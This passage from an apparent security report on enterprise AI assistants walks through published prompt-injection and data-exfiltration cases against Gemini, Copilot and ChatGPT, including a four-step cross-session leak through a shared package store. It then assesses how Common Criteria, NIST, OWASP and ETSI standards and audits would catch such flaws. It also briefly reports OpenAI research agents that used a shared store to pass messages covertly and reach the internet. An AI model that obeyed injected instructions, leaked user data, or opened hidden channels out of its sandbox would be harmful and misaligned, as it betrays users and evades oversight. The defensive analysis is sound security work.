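SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the security firm Miggo found a way to leak private calendar data through Google's assistant Gemini without a web request. An attacker could send someone a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini about her schedule, it could summarise her private meetings and put the summary in a new event, which exposed it. Calendar's privacy controls protected the original meetings, but Gemini read them on the user's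 behalf and copied their contents elsewhere. Google added protections after Miggo notified it, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026).

A filter on web addresses and outgoing mail would have missed this leak. If the personnel assistant can write to a shared calendar or document, the company has to treat that access as a way for data to get out.

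The fourth case is an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes how an attacker could take sensitive personal data from a user's session after the user clicked one link. The user did not have to type anything or install a plugin. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so checking its destination would not have protected the user. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

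### A shared service between isolated sessions

ChatGPT can run code for a user inside a container, an environment isolated from other users' sessions. The containers had no direct internet access and could not connect to one another, but in 2026 the security company Check Point published two findings showing that data could still leave through them.

The first, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), revealed a path from the container to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could leak the user's messages and uploaded files without the user's approval. A custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else, could do the same if its author had designed it to. On a personal blog, jcmunera identifies the path as DNS, the system that looks up the numeric address for a domain name. A lookup eventually reaches a server controlled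 by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can collect data written into the name being looked up. OpenAI finished deploying its fix on 20 February 2026.

Check Point Research published the second finding on 8 September. The leak used OpenAI's internal package store, which every container could reach. Code often needs software packages from the internet, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from this store, which is built on a product called Artifactory. The store can attach short notes, called properties, to each item. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that a container's credentials allowed it to write these notes as well as read them. One user's container could therefore leave a note that another user's container could read.

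The demonstration had four steps:

1. The attacker got an instruction into the victim's session. This could be in a prompt she pasted, a shared conversation she opened or a custom GPT she used.
2. From a separate account, the attacker left a command in a note on the package store.
3. The victim sent an ordinary message. While answering it, ChatGPT also read the note and carried out the command, which was to fetch data from her connected Gmail account.
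4. Her session wrote the result in the store's notes, and the attacker's session read it there.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that the researchers split data too long for one note into pieces and reassembled it at the other end. The attacker could also try to reach the victim's conversation history, uploaded files and other connected services, within the permissions of her session. The one sign the victim got was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared with the answer only after ChatGPT had read the mail, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026).

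OpenAI took the package store out of service. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app acts. The approval request could have alerted the victim before her email was read, if she had noticed that her question had nothing to do with Gmail.

A design review could easily miss this path, because the containers have no direct connections to each other and the package store looks like a service that only delivers software. A reviewer would find it only by asking what one session can write that another can read. Read-only credentials would have closed the path, but they might still have left a slower signal between sessions, for instance if one session's download made the same package load faster for the next.

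A tester can check for this by writing a marker from one account and looking for it from another, as Check Point did to confirm the flaw.

Some of OpenAI's AI agents found a similar path without an attacker's help. IlSoftware.it compares Check Point's finding with an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026. During internal security tests, research models wrote files to Artifactory to exchange messages. They later got it to make internet requests for them, and their activity reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not part of a product and used different vulnerabilities, but in both cases supposedly separate sessions could communicate through a service they shared.

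### A shared link that ran code

*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes the sixth flaw, which did not depend on tricking the model. An attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation through the normal sharing feature and send someone the link. Opening the link was enough to give the attacker's code control of the victim's signed-in session.

ChatGPT can show web code as a working page, called a preview. It runs the preview in a frame that the browser treats as a different website, so code inside the frame cannot read the page around it. Goyal's team used a conversation that also contained an interactive graph to get their code out of the frame and run it as part of ChatGPT's own page. The code listed the victim's conversations, read one that she had never shared and sent data from it to an outside server. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026, two days before Goyal published the report.

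A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented this leak. The fix could have left the attack success rates in a system card unchanged.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a similarly conventional flaw, of a kind that, like SQL injection, has a standard remedy. Codex did not sanitize the names of branches, which are parallel versions of a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, so a name could contain a command that Codex's container would run. An attacker could use this to steal Codex's GitHub access tokens. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI patched the flaw on 5 February 2026, about seven weeks after researchers reported it.

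### Which claim failed

The table compares the six main cases. I leave out the DNS path and the Codex flaw.

| Case | Private data within reach | Attacker's way in | Way out | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | E-mail | Image address, forwarded by Teams | Flow |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail inbox | E-mail | Request from OpenAI's servers | Flow |
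| Gemini invitation | Private meetings | Calendar invitation | New calendar event | Flow |
| Reprompt | Personal data available to Copilot | Link | Hijacked Copilot session | Flow |
| ChatGPT package store | Gmail, files and conversation history | Prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT | Notes in the package store | Flow and access |
| ChatGPT shared link | Private conversations | Code in a shared conversation | Request from the victim's browser | Flow |

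The flow claim failed in all six cases, and each time the user whose session the attacker exploited was entitled to the data. The access claim failed only in the package-store case, where the victim's e-mail data ended up in the ChatGPT session of the attacker, who had no right to read it. The victim's connection to Gmail worked as intended, but nothing controlled who could read the notes.

The shared link counts as a flow failure because saved conversations are copies of what was in the model's context. A flow claim limited to the model's replies, e-mails and web requests would not have covered them.

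A permissions-only review checks whether each user may read what the assistant fetches for her. It would have found no violation in any of these cases, because the victim was allowed to read everything the assistant fetched in her session. Permissions still limit how much an attack on her can expose.

The count does not show that access failures are rare. Outside researchers can easily test a public product with two accounts of their own, but they usually cannot test a company's internal assistant. If such an assistant uses one powerful account for everybody, as in the systems Carlay reviews, the company may be the only one to find out, and it has little reason to publish this.

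### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025) uses EchoLeak to illustrate what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. A system that combines all three is open to this kind of theft. He describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia calls it the first practical attack of its kind. Both descriptions can be right, because Ravia's claim rests on narrower features, such as the attack needing no click and the wide range of data it could take.

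All six cases contain the three parts, but this supports the rule less than it appears to, because every leak by definition involves private data and a way out. Only the untrusted content could have been missing. An assistant can also disclose data by mistake without any untrusted content, as Astra did in some of OpenAI's tests of ambiguous office work, so removing untrusted content would not prevent every leak.

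The rule is more useful for deciding what to remove. The personnel assistant has all three parts, since it reads pay records, receives e-mails from strangers and can send mail. The company can remove one of them for each task, for example by stopping the assistant from sending anything after it has read outside mail.

To apply the rule, the company has to identify the parts correctly, and the cases suggest that the route by which data leaves is the hardest to identify. Someone relying on the design of ChatGPT's containers would have wrongly recorded that they had no outward connection. Someone looking for internet access might also have overlooked Gemini's ability to create a calendar event.

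Untrusted content is easy to underestimate too. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a report on later flaws in ChatGPT, notes that any connected service can be both a source of private data and a way in for instructions. Connecting the personnel assistant to a document store could therefore add two of the three parts at once.

The shared link shows a limit of applying the rule only to the model. The victim's browser had access to the private conversations, ran the attacker's code and connected to an outside server, so taking tools away from the model would not have separated the three.

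### Demonstrations are not known thefts

All six cases are demonstrations by researchers, and none of these accounts identifies a victim of theft. For EchoLeak, Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports only that there was no evidence of malicious use. The second statement is weaker, particularly for an attack that hides its own source. The weight either statement deserves depends on what logs Microsoft kept and how thoroughly it searched them.

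Descriptions of these flaws often blur the difference between an attack that works on a product in use and one that criminals are known to have used. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, calls its attack a "real-world" exploit in its subtitle. The attack did work on a product in use, but no criminal is known to have used it.

Incident databases can record a possible data theft as an actual one. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary stating that data theft "had already occurred", but the summary names no victim, and Radware describes its own work as demonstrations. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), about a flaw in Google's products, states that harm had occurred because attackers "could steal data without detection", which shows only that theft was possible. The OECD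 warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view. A company that used these entries to count thefts would probably count too many.

### What published flaws leave out

One working demonstration refutes a claim that data cannot leave by a certain path, no matter how many earlier tests found no leak. The package-store attack refuted the claim that isolated containers could not exchange data. Check Point also warns, according to TechRadar, that other platforms may have the same design weakness, and a patch to ChatGPT does not protect them.

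These cases cannot show how often assistants leak data. The "100% success rate" quoted in Hackread's article on ShadowLeak describes the researchers' finished attack in their own demonstration. Estimating how common such flaws are would require knowing how many products researchers examined and how many attempts failed, and researchers have little reason to publish either number.

They also choose their targets. A flaw in ChatGPT or Copilot attracts far more attention than one in a small company's payroll assistant, so a product with no published flaws may be one that nobody has examined. Many of the finders sell security products, which gives them a reason to favour dramatic cases and to stress that existing defences are inadequate. Ravia, for example, ends by recommending a safeguard that Aim Labs developed. This commercial interest is less of a reason to doubt the basic findings, since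 the vendors went on to fix the flaws.

Delays before publication hide other flaws. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak in January 2025, but the public report appeared on 11 June. A company that searched for known flaws in Copilot that April would not have found this one, even though Microsoft had not finished the patch. The delay protects users from attackers who would copy the method, but it also means that a product with no published flaws may still have one that the vendor is fixing.

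Vendors also find flaws themselves and may never disclose them. According to jcmunera, OpenAI confirmed that it had already found the problem behind the DNS path internally. If Check Point had not found it too, customers might never have learned that their uploaded files had been at risk.

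## Product evaluation standards and their tests

A company that buys an assistant may not hear about every flaw its vendor finds, but it can ask for an independent evaluation against a published standard. Such a standard lists requirements, the evidence needed for each, and how an assessor should reach a verdict. For the access claim, a requirement might be that the personnel assistant checks permissions on every read. The evidence would be the permission rules, a description of every path to the records, and the results of calls that the assistant should refuse. The assessor reads the evidence, repeats some of the calls, and records a pass or a fail.

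This procedure works better for ordinary code than for a language model. If a model follows the instructions in one of every 200 hostile e-mails, the verdict depends on how many e-mails the assessor sends, how well they are crafted and what failure rate the standard allows.

### Common Criteria and the security target

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer first writes a security target. This document identifies the target of evaluation, which is the exact product version, or part of a product, that the evaluators will examine. It also lists the threats, the functions that counter them and the assumptions about everything outside the target. An accredited laboratory examines the evidence, and a national body decides whether to issue a certificate.

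The developer picks the security functions from a catalogue. For the access claim, FDP_ACC sets which users, records and operations the access rules cover, and FDP_ACF sets the rules. FDP_IFC and FDP_IFF do the same for information flows. FDP_RIP requires that data left over from one use of a resource be unavailable to the next user, which matters if the assistant's sessions share memory or a cache.

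A second catalogue sets out the evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence | Example for the personnel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ADV_ARC | An explanation of why nobody can bypass the security functions or tamper with them | Every path to a pay record passes the check, and the model cannot write to the permission table |
| ADV_FSP | A specification of the interfaces | The arguments and error messages of each tool |
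| ADV_TDS and ADV_IMP | The design and the source code | The code that compares an employee with the manager's list of reports |
| ATE_FUN and ATE_COV | The developer's tests, matched to the interfaces | Calls for each combination of role, tool and record |
| ATE_IND | The evaluator's own tests | A repeated sample of those calls, plus new ones |
| AVA_VAN | A vulnerability analysis with penetration tests | Attempts to get a colleague's salary from an ordinary staff account |

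ADV_ARC largely overlaps with the first two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The evidence requirements become stricter across seven packages, EAL1 to EAL7. From EAL4 the evaluator examines source code, and from EAL6 the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy. Machine-checked proofs about an enforcement layer could contribute to that model.

### Scoring an attack by its difficulty

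Vulnerability analysis has five grades, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest grade, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and tries to exploit them. From the second grade up, the evaluator also studies the design documents to find new weaknesses. The evaluator scores each working attack using the companion methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, by adding points for what an attacker needs to carry it out.

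| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 |
| Skill | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built kinds 9 |

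The easiest working attack then decides the grade.

| Score of the easiest attack | Highest grade the product can pass |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | None |
| 10–13 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose an employee with no special skills spends an afternoon telling the personnel assistant stories and learns a colleague's salary. She used public information, her own account and a laptop, so her attack scores 0 or 1 and the assistant fails every grade. If the only working attack took a security expert two weeks, it would score at most 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, and the assistant would still fail every grade.

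Attacks on ordinary code can score higher. Suppose the easiest way around the pay-record tool's check takes a month (4 points) and requires an expert (6), restricted design documents (3) and easy access (1). That attack scores 14, so the tool would pass AVA_VAN.3, the grade that EAL4 requires.

### A target that treats the model as untrusted

The developer could define the target as the enforcement layer alone, which consists of the tools, the permission check, the filter on document search and the check on outgoing messages. In the security target, the developer would then treat the model as an untrusted user that may make any call to these interfaces. Baig and colleagues assume the same kind of attacker. A test program that replaces the model can produce much of the evidence.

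The structure of current models is another reason to draw the line here. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that these models have no enforcement point between the developer's instructions, the user's input and third-party content. An evaluator needs to examine a function that enforces this separation, and the first place to find one is the code around the model.

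A certificate for the enforcement layer would not depend on how well the model resists persuasion, so the company could change models and keep the main argument, as long as the new model reached data only through the same interfaces. But the certificate might leave out much of the flow claim. For example, it might not cover an injection that adds a salary to a reply the rules allow. To cover that case, the target would have to include something like the labels in FIDES.

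A developer can also define the scope of the evaluation too narrowly. The security target might exclude the search index and assume that it contains only documents everyone may read. The certificate would be valid, but an employee could still find a salary table through document search. Buyers therefore have to read the assumptions as well as the grade. They can also agree on a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, so that the vendor does not set the scope alone.

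### A target that includes the model

If the target included the model, the certificate would come closer to showing what the company wants to know, which is whether the whole assistant keeps salaries private. But the design evidence would be hard to supply. ADV_TDS requires a description of the product's parts and what each contributes to security. A developer can describe a model's architecture and training, but cannot identify the part that refuses a stranger's instructions.

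Identifying the evaluated version is also difficult when the company rents the model. Zhou and colleagues define a goal called service integrity, which requires that

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε for every request x in the workload

Here M\*(x) is the distribution of answers from the model the customer contracted for, S(x) is the distribution of answers the customer actually receives, and D measures the difference between them. The definition also requires the bill to match the published prices. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations with their list of security goals, and none of the seven covered service integrity from the customer's side. A certificate for M\* would not establish that the company's provider is running M\*.

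Scoring attacks probably causes the most trouble. An attack that works one time in a thousand still works, because the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt takes a minute and succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p minutes on average. For p = 0.1%, that is about 17 hours, which is still short enough to score no points for time.

For a product to pass even the lowest grade, an unskilled attack with standard equipment and unlimited access would have to score all ten points on time alone. It would need to last more than two months, or about 88,000 attempts at one a minute. The company would therefore need to show that fewer than about 1 in 88,000 attempts succeed, which takes roughly 264,000 independent trials without a success for 95% confidence.

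Published attack experiments are far from that figure. Even against the most resistant combination of model and defence, Nasr and colleagues' successful searches took a median of 110 queries, or less than two hours at one query a minute. Scoring the attacker as an expert (6) with specialised equipment (4) and easy access (1) gives 11 points, enough only for the two lowest grades. Once somebody publishes a working attack text, the next attacker needs neither the expertise nor the equipment.

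The same model can score better inside a system that limits attempts. If the assistant locks an account after ten refused calls, an attacker with one account cannot make 88,000 attempts. An evaluator might then rate the window of opportunity as difficult, which is worth ten points, enough on its own for AVA_VAN.2. A lockout does not help, however, against a malicious e-mail that works the first time.

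### NIST's controls and the assessor's methods

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use and other organisations can adopt. An organisation starts from a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a breach would do, and adjusts it. Many controls contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, for details such as how often to test.

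| Control | What it requires | In the moderate baseline? | Use for the personnel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the approved permissions | Yes | The access claim |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Enforce rules on where information may go | Yes | The flow claim |
| AC-25, reference monitor | Meet Anderson's three requirements | No | The enforcement layer as a whole |
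| SC-4, information in shared system resources | Prevent unintended transfers through shared resources | Yes | Caches, logs and stores that several sessions use |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Stop data being taken out, and test this at a chosen frequency | No | Searches for marker records in outgoing traffic |
| SA-11, developer testing | Test to a chosen depth and coverage, and correct the flaws | Yes | The table of roles, tools and records |
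| CA-8, penetration testing | Attack chosen systems at a chosen frequency | No | Attack experiments on the complete assistant |

AC-25 is in none of the three baselines, so a company can meet even the high baseline without a reference monitor. AC-4(1), an optional extension of AC-4, enforces flow rules using labels on the information, its source and its destination. A company could use AC-4(1) to require a design like FIDES.

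SC-4 covers the weakness in ChatGPT's package store, but an assessor would have found it only after recognising the store as a shared resource that sessions could write to.

A companion document, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into statements that the assessor must determine to be true or not. It offers three methods. For AC-3 in the personnel assistant, an assessor could use them as follows:

- **Examine:** read the permission rules, the settings and the list of paths into the model's context.
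- **Interview:** ask the administrator who updates the list of managers what happens when an employee changes teams.
- **Test:** sign in as the former manager and request the employee's pay record.

The interview can reveal problems that the other two methods miss. If the personnel office updates the list only once a month, the software may correctly enforce an outdated list and show the former manager a salary. A test run just after an update would not detect this problem.

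The assessor records each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", but the methods can vary in depth and coverage. One assessor might mark AC-3 as satisfied after reading a policy and trying a few calls, and another only after 1,440 calls covering every role, tool and class of record. The company needs to see the assessment plan to know how thoroughly the control was assessed.

### The overlays for AI systems

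NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), lists five planned uses: assistants based on language models, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The personnel assistant would need at least the overlays for language-model assistants and single agents, because it answers questions and calls tools.

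NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The change did not alter earlier documents. The only draft overlay on the project page, as updated on 20 October, is an annotated outline for predictive AI dated January 2026.

In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish full drafts of an overview and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. Neither appears on the October page. NIST planned to publish the volumes for generative AI, developers and agents after those two, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

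In one of the outline's two examples, which is close to personnel work, a model screens job applicants' CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed, so it processes text written by outsiders. The outline assumes that the organisation already meets the moderate baseline. It proposes adding controls that include penetration testing (CA-8), preventing data exfiltration (SC-7(10)) and penetration testing by the developer (SA-11(05)), none of which that baseline requires. It also proposes SA-17(03), on showing that a system corresponds to its formal specification. If NIST kept these proposals in an overlay for agents, the company would have to run penetration tests on its assistant and check for data exfiltration, as well as check permissions.

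The outline's lists, which NIST describes as incomplete, include neither AC-4 nor AC-25. The assumed baseline already contains AC-4, but it also contains AC-6, on least privilege, and the outline still adds advice on applying AC-6 to AI, extending minimum access rights to "users, services, models, and pipelines". An overlay for agents would need equally specific advice on AC-4, since an agent can send data out in ways that a predictive model without tools cannot.

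Overlays can also recommend values for the blanks in the controls. Of the eleven example controls in the outline, NIST marks only vulnerability scanning for such recommendations. It does not propose how often to run exfiltration tests, although its questions to reviewers leave room for more detail and new controls.

### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is written specifically for AI systems. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, and OWASP intends the requirements to be testable. Level 1 applies to all AI applications. Level 2 is for production systems, including those that process personal data, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other high-value targets. The personnel assistant should therefore meet at least Level 2.

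Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can check this by reading the schedule and confirming that the credentials changed. OWASP recommends including the version in each citation because requirement numbers can change. The pre-release inventory of controls, *付録 D* (Appendix D), lists the same requirement as 9.4.4. It also cites chapters 13 and 14, which the final version does not have.

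The table applies a selection of pre-release requirements to the personnel assistant. Their numbers and wording may differ in version 1.0.

| Pre-release number | Subject | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3.3 | Row-level security and masking of individual fields | Pass or fail |
| 9.6.1 | Permission for each agent action, including its arguments and the data it covers | Pass or fail |
| 9.6.4 | Enforcement that the model's output cannot bypass | Pass or fail |
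| 9.2.2 | Human approval tied to the exact action | Pass or fail |
| 4.3.5 | Outgoing traffic only to approved destinations, with logs | Pass or fail |
| 5.2.4 | Classification labels that carry over to outputs | Pass or fail if code carries the labels, a rate if a model assigns them |
| 2.1.1 | Detection of prompt injection | Pass or fail for having a detector, a rate for how well it works |
| 11.1.3 | Automated measurement of harmful content | A rate |
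| 11.6.4 | Stress tests of detectors, including adaptive attacks | A rate |
| 11.8.2 | A security review of planned actions that injection cannot override | Depends on the reviewer |

Of these requirements, 5.3.3, on row-level security, is the most directly relevant to the access claim. If the search index is in the same database as the pay records, an assessor can plant marker records there and search for them as an employee. The final standard also has a chapter on memory, embeddings and vector databases, so an index outside the payroll database is still within its scope.

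According to the pre-release preface, *序文*, agents cannot distinguish injected instructions from legitimate ones. If so, requirement 9.6.4 matters more than any requirement on detection. Testers can check 9.6.4 by replacing the model with a test program. Requirement 9.2.2 rules out approval that covers a tool but not the exact message, which is the weaker kind that Dongol examined.

A pass on 2.1.1 shows much less. The inventory describes the control as a ruleset or service for detecting injections, so a company could meet that description with PromptGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

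Requirement 11.8.2 is the most awkward case because its test depends on the reviewer chosen under 11.8.1. That requirement, 11.8.1, requires high-risk actions to be reviewed before they run, and allows a second model, a rule-based checker or a self-review step to do it. If the reviewer is a short program, 11.8.2 can be tested as pass or fail, but if it is another language model, the test must measure a rate.

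The pre-release chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, aims to limit agents to "authorized, intended, and bounded actions". Code can check whether an action is authorized by using a permission table, and whether it is bounded by using a spending limit. It is harder to check whether the user intended an action, such as sending an e-mail to her lender. Her approval of the exact message is probably the best available evidence.

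Version 1.0 kept much of this material. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a consultancy's summary by Beard, lists requirements on human approval, tool isolation, agent identity and authorisation at run time. The standard's chapter on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, also requires screening tool responses for indirect injection before they enter the model's context. The company can test whether the screening runs on every response, but how well it detects injections is again measured as a rate.

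### ETSI's baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223 in April 2025 as a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It later turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. The baseline has 13 principles that cover the stages from design to disposal. The provisions under each principle use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

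ETSI assigns these duties by role. If the company buys the personnel assistant, the vendor is the developer and the company is the system operator. If the company builds the assistant on a rented model, it is both developer and system operator for the application, and the model's provider is also a developer.

Principle 6 covers secure infrastructure, including access controls for interfaces, models and data. An assessor could check whether the company has reviewed these controls, then test them using the table of roles and tools. Under Principle 9, developers must test before release and operators before deployment. ETSI also recommends independent testers with relevant skills. Principle 12 covers monitoring, and the log of refused calls would be useful evidence of it.

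Most of these provisions are pass-or-fail, but they often require only that an activity took place. A company that sent the assistant ten well-known injections before deployment has tested it, and so has one that hired a team to test it for a month. The baseline helps identify vendors that skipped an activity, such as testing, but is much less helpful for comparing two vendors that both did it.

### Success rates, attempts and adaptive attacks

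The standards handle the missing numbers in different ways.

| Standard | Tolerable attack success rate | Number of attempts | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | None, since one sufficiently easy attack is enough to fail | Matters only through time and opportunity | The evaluator looks for new weaknesses in the product from AVA_VAN.2 |
| SP 800-53 | None | None, though the organisation chooses how often and how deeply to test | Depends on the penetration test the organisation specifies |
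| AISVS, pre-release chapter 11 | The organisation defines a threshold | None | Level 3 only |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | None | None | No specific duty |

The two AISVS requirements on adaptive attacks, 11.2.4 and 11.6.4, come from the pre-release chapter *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*. Under that text, the personnel assistant could meet Level 2 without being tested against an attack designed to defeat its defences, even though it has access to everyone's salary. Level 1 requires a suite of hostile prompts, run on every model update, but the suite becomes a static benchmark if nobody revises it.

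Even at Level 3, requirement 11.2.4 calls only for "no measurable robustness loss across releases". An assistant can therefore pass when 40% of attacks succeed against it, as long as 40% also succeeded against the previous release. A small test makes passing easier still, because a tester who runs 100 trials of each version will probably not detect a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 2%.

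The threshold in 11.1.3 applies to harmful content, so the company would have to count salary disclosures separately and set a threshold for them. One requirement in the pre-release chapter, 11.3.3, comes close to a fixed pass mark. Under it, attacks meant to determine whether a record was in the training data should do no meaningfully better than guessing. A test of salary disclosures has no such natural reference point unless the company insists on zero.

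A standard that requires adaptive attacks also needs to define them. For their survey, Zhou and colleagues had two researchers independently classify 30 studies. The researchers' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on the type of study but 0.71 on whether it used adaptive attacks, the lowest of any category. That is still fairly good, but if specialists reading the same papers differ on this point, two assessors could easily reach different verdicts on the same test.

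OWASP's separate testing guide, *AI security testing*, is more practical. It advises testers to confirm that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it, because otherwise they cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. It then recommends testing for injection through every external source, including documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. The guide also separates single-message attacks from attacks over longer conversations, because resistance to the first does not predict resistance to the second.

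There are decent reasons not to set one attack success rate in a general standard. A rate of 1% might be acceptable for an assistant that reads public manuals and unacceptable for one that reads payroll data. Vendors would also tune their products to the prescribed test. But if the standard sets no threshold, a company can choose one after seeing its test results.

The company can avoid this by writing the numbers into its purchase contract before testing starts. For example, it could require that the assistant make no disclosures in 300 independently chosen scenarios. In each scenario, testers who know the design and see the system's responses would make up to 100 adaptive attempts. If the assistant passed, the company could be 95% confident that such an attacker would succeed in fewer than 1% of similar scenarios. The contract should allow no failures by the pay-record tool, because even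 one call that returns a forbidden record is a bug to fix.

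## Audits, certificates and legal duties

A vendor is more likely to offer the company an auditor's report or a certificate than to accept numbers like these in a contract. These documents can be good evidence for the access claim, but they are usually weaker evidence for the flow claim because few of them require anyone to attack the assistant.

### What an auditor's opinion covers

Providers of online services often offer a SOC 2 report, which follows the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the provider describes its system and asserts that the controls are suitably designed. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on both points. In some engagements, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked and lists the tests and their results. The report can cover security, availability, processing integrity,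 confidentiality or privacy, so the company should check that it covers confidentiality.

A Type 1 report applies to a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually 6–12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). A Type 2 opinion covers both the design of the controls and how well they operated (Department of Labor, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022).

Suppose the personnel assistant's vendor lists this control: "The service checks the signed-in user's permissions before returning a record." In a Type 1 report dated 31 March, the auditor finds the control suitably designed on that day. In a Type 2 report for April to September, she also finds that it worked over those six months. If the vendor adds document search in October, neither report covers it.

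Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, a report without tests of controls is not evidence that the controls worked. The *Application and Other Explanatory Material* from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) requires auditors to consider whether readers will mistake a report on the design of controls already in use for assurance about their operation.

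A clean report may also leave out parts of the system that matter to the company. Under the carve-out method, a report excludes a subcontractor's controls. If the vendor rents its language model, the report might not cover how the model's provider keeps customers' prompts apart. Other controls, such as keeping the list of managers up to date, may depend on the customer. The PCAOB tells auditors who rely on such a report to check that the customer is carrying out those controls.

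An audit's result also depends on the control objectives. The PCAOB distinguishes deficiencies in operation, where a control doesn't work as designed, from deficiencies in design, where it would miss its objective even if it did. A permission check that stops running during an outage is deficient in operation. The lack of any check on outgoing messages is a design deficiency only if the objectives include stopping leaks. A vendor whose sole objective is that users can read only permitted records could therefore get a clean opinion on a product with a flaw like EchoLeak.

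### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It has two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, and a review gives limited assurance. The table applies both levels to the personnel assistant's access checks.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
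| Risk that the auditor's conclusion is wrong | Acceptably low | Acceptable, but higher |
| Form of the conclusion | The checks were effective in all material respects | Nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that they were not |
| Likely work | Repeat calls as different users, inspect code and logs | Mostly question the developers, with fewer direct tests |

The last row follows the AUASB, which expects limited assurance engagements to rely more on enquiries and less on observing, repeating or inspecting the control. The auditor may also examine fewer items or visit fewer sites. An auditor could therefore report that "nothing came to our attention" when nobody had sent the assistant a hostile e-mail during the engagement. The IAASB's rules require a limited assurance report to summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance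 engagement.

Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. According to the IAASB, the level of assurance ordinarily can't be quantified, so the company can't treat "reasonable" as meaning 95% confidence.

For attack experiments, the company might do better with an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, in which the practitioner carries out specified tests and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. A finding might be that testers made 100 attempts in each of 300 scenarios and obtained a salary in two scenarios. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the US government's manual for auditing information systems, tells auditors to relate the faults they find to the number of cases examined, and to limit their conclusions if the results cannot be projected to other cases. The results of most attack experiments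 cannot be, because the attacks are not a random sample of what outsiders will try.

### Testing an automated control once

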